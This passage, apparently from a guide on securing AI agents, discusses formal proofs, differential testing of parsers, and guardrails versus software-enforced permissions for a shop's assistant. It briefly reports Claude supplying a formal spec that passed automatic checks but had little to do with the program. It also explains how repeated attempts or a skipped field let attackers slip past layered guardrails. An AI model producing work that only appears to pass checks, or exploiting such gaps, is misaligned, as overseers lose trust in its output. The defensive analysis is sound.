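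A proof can also be about the wrong thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how one program keeps several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description from the original research paper. That description passed every automatic check but had little to do with the program. So a human has to review what a proof claims, even if one machine wrote the proof and another checked it.

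Tolmach and Klaus also describe an easier method, which is to run a program and its formal model on the same generated inputs and compare the results. An operator could do the same with two parsers and look for requests they parse differently. This can find disagreements without proving that none are left. It also requires a copy of the provider's parser, which customers of a cloud service usually don't have.

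For most operators, narrower permissions and fault injection are a better use of time than proofs. Proofs make more sense for gateway makers, because one proof about a parser or a sandbox would benefit thousands of customers.

### Guardrails and permissions

People who build and study these systems disagree about how far to trust a guardrail. Some think an imperfect check is well worth having. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that defense in depth is better than relying on one measure because no single AI safety technique is reliable enough. Yang's figures for a judge combined with patterns support this for ordinary mistakes, and an operator would be foolish to give up that protection.

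The other view is that guardrails can't replace permissions enforced by ordinary software. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, reviewed 128 papers on agent security and argue that protecting individual components isn't enough. They want to combine defenses in the model with defenses in the surrounding system, such as isolation and access control. Yang also warns against counting on two independent layers when an attacker is adapting to them.

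A low miss rate offers less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If two independent checks together miss 0.25% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 22% chance of getting at least one past both. With the 1% shared fault, the chance is over 70%. Even that figure understates the risk if the fault is a skipped field, because the 1% describes the shop's ordinary traffic, and an attacker who discovers the field can use it every time.

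Repeated attempts don't defeat permissions in this way. If the shop's payment software refuses any refund above $50, the thousandth request for $5,000 fails like the first, unless the software has a flaw of its own. When the harm would come from an action, the shop should therefore enforce the limit in the payment system or the database and use the guardrail to reduce how often requests reach that limit.

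Permissions help much less when the harm is in the words themselves. The assistant has to be allowed to write to customers, and no access setting can separate good advice about a pesticide from advice that could poison someone. The shop has to rely on the model's training and on imperfect checks, unless a person reads every answer before it is sent.
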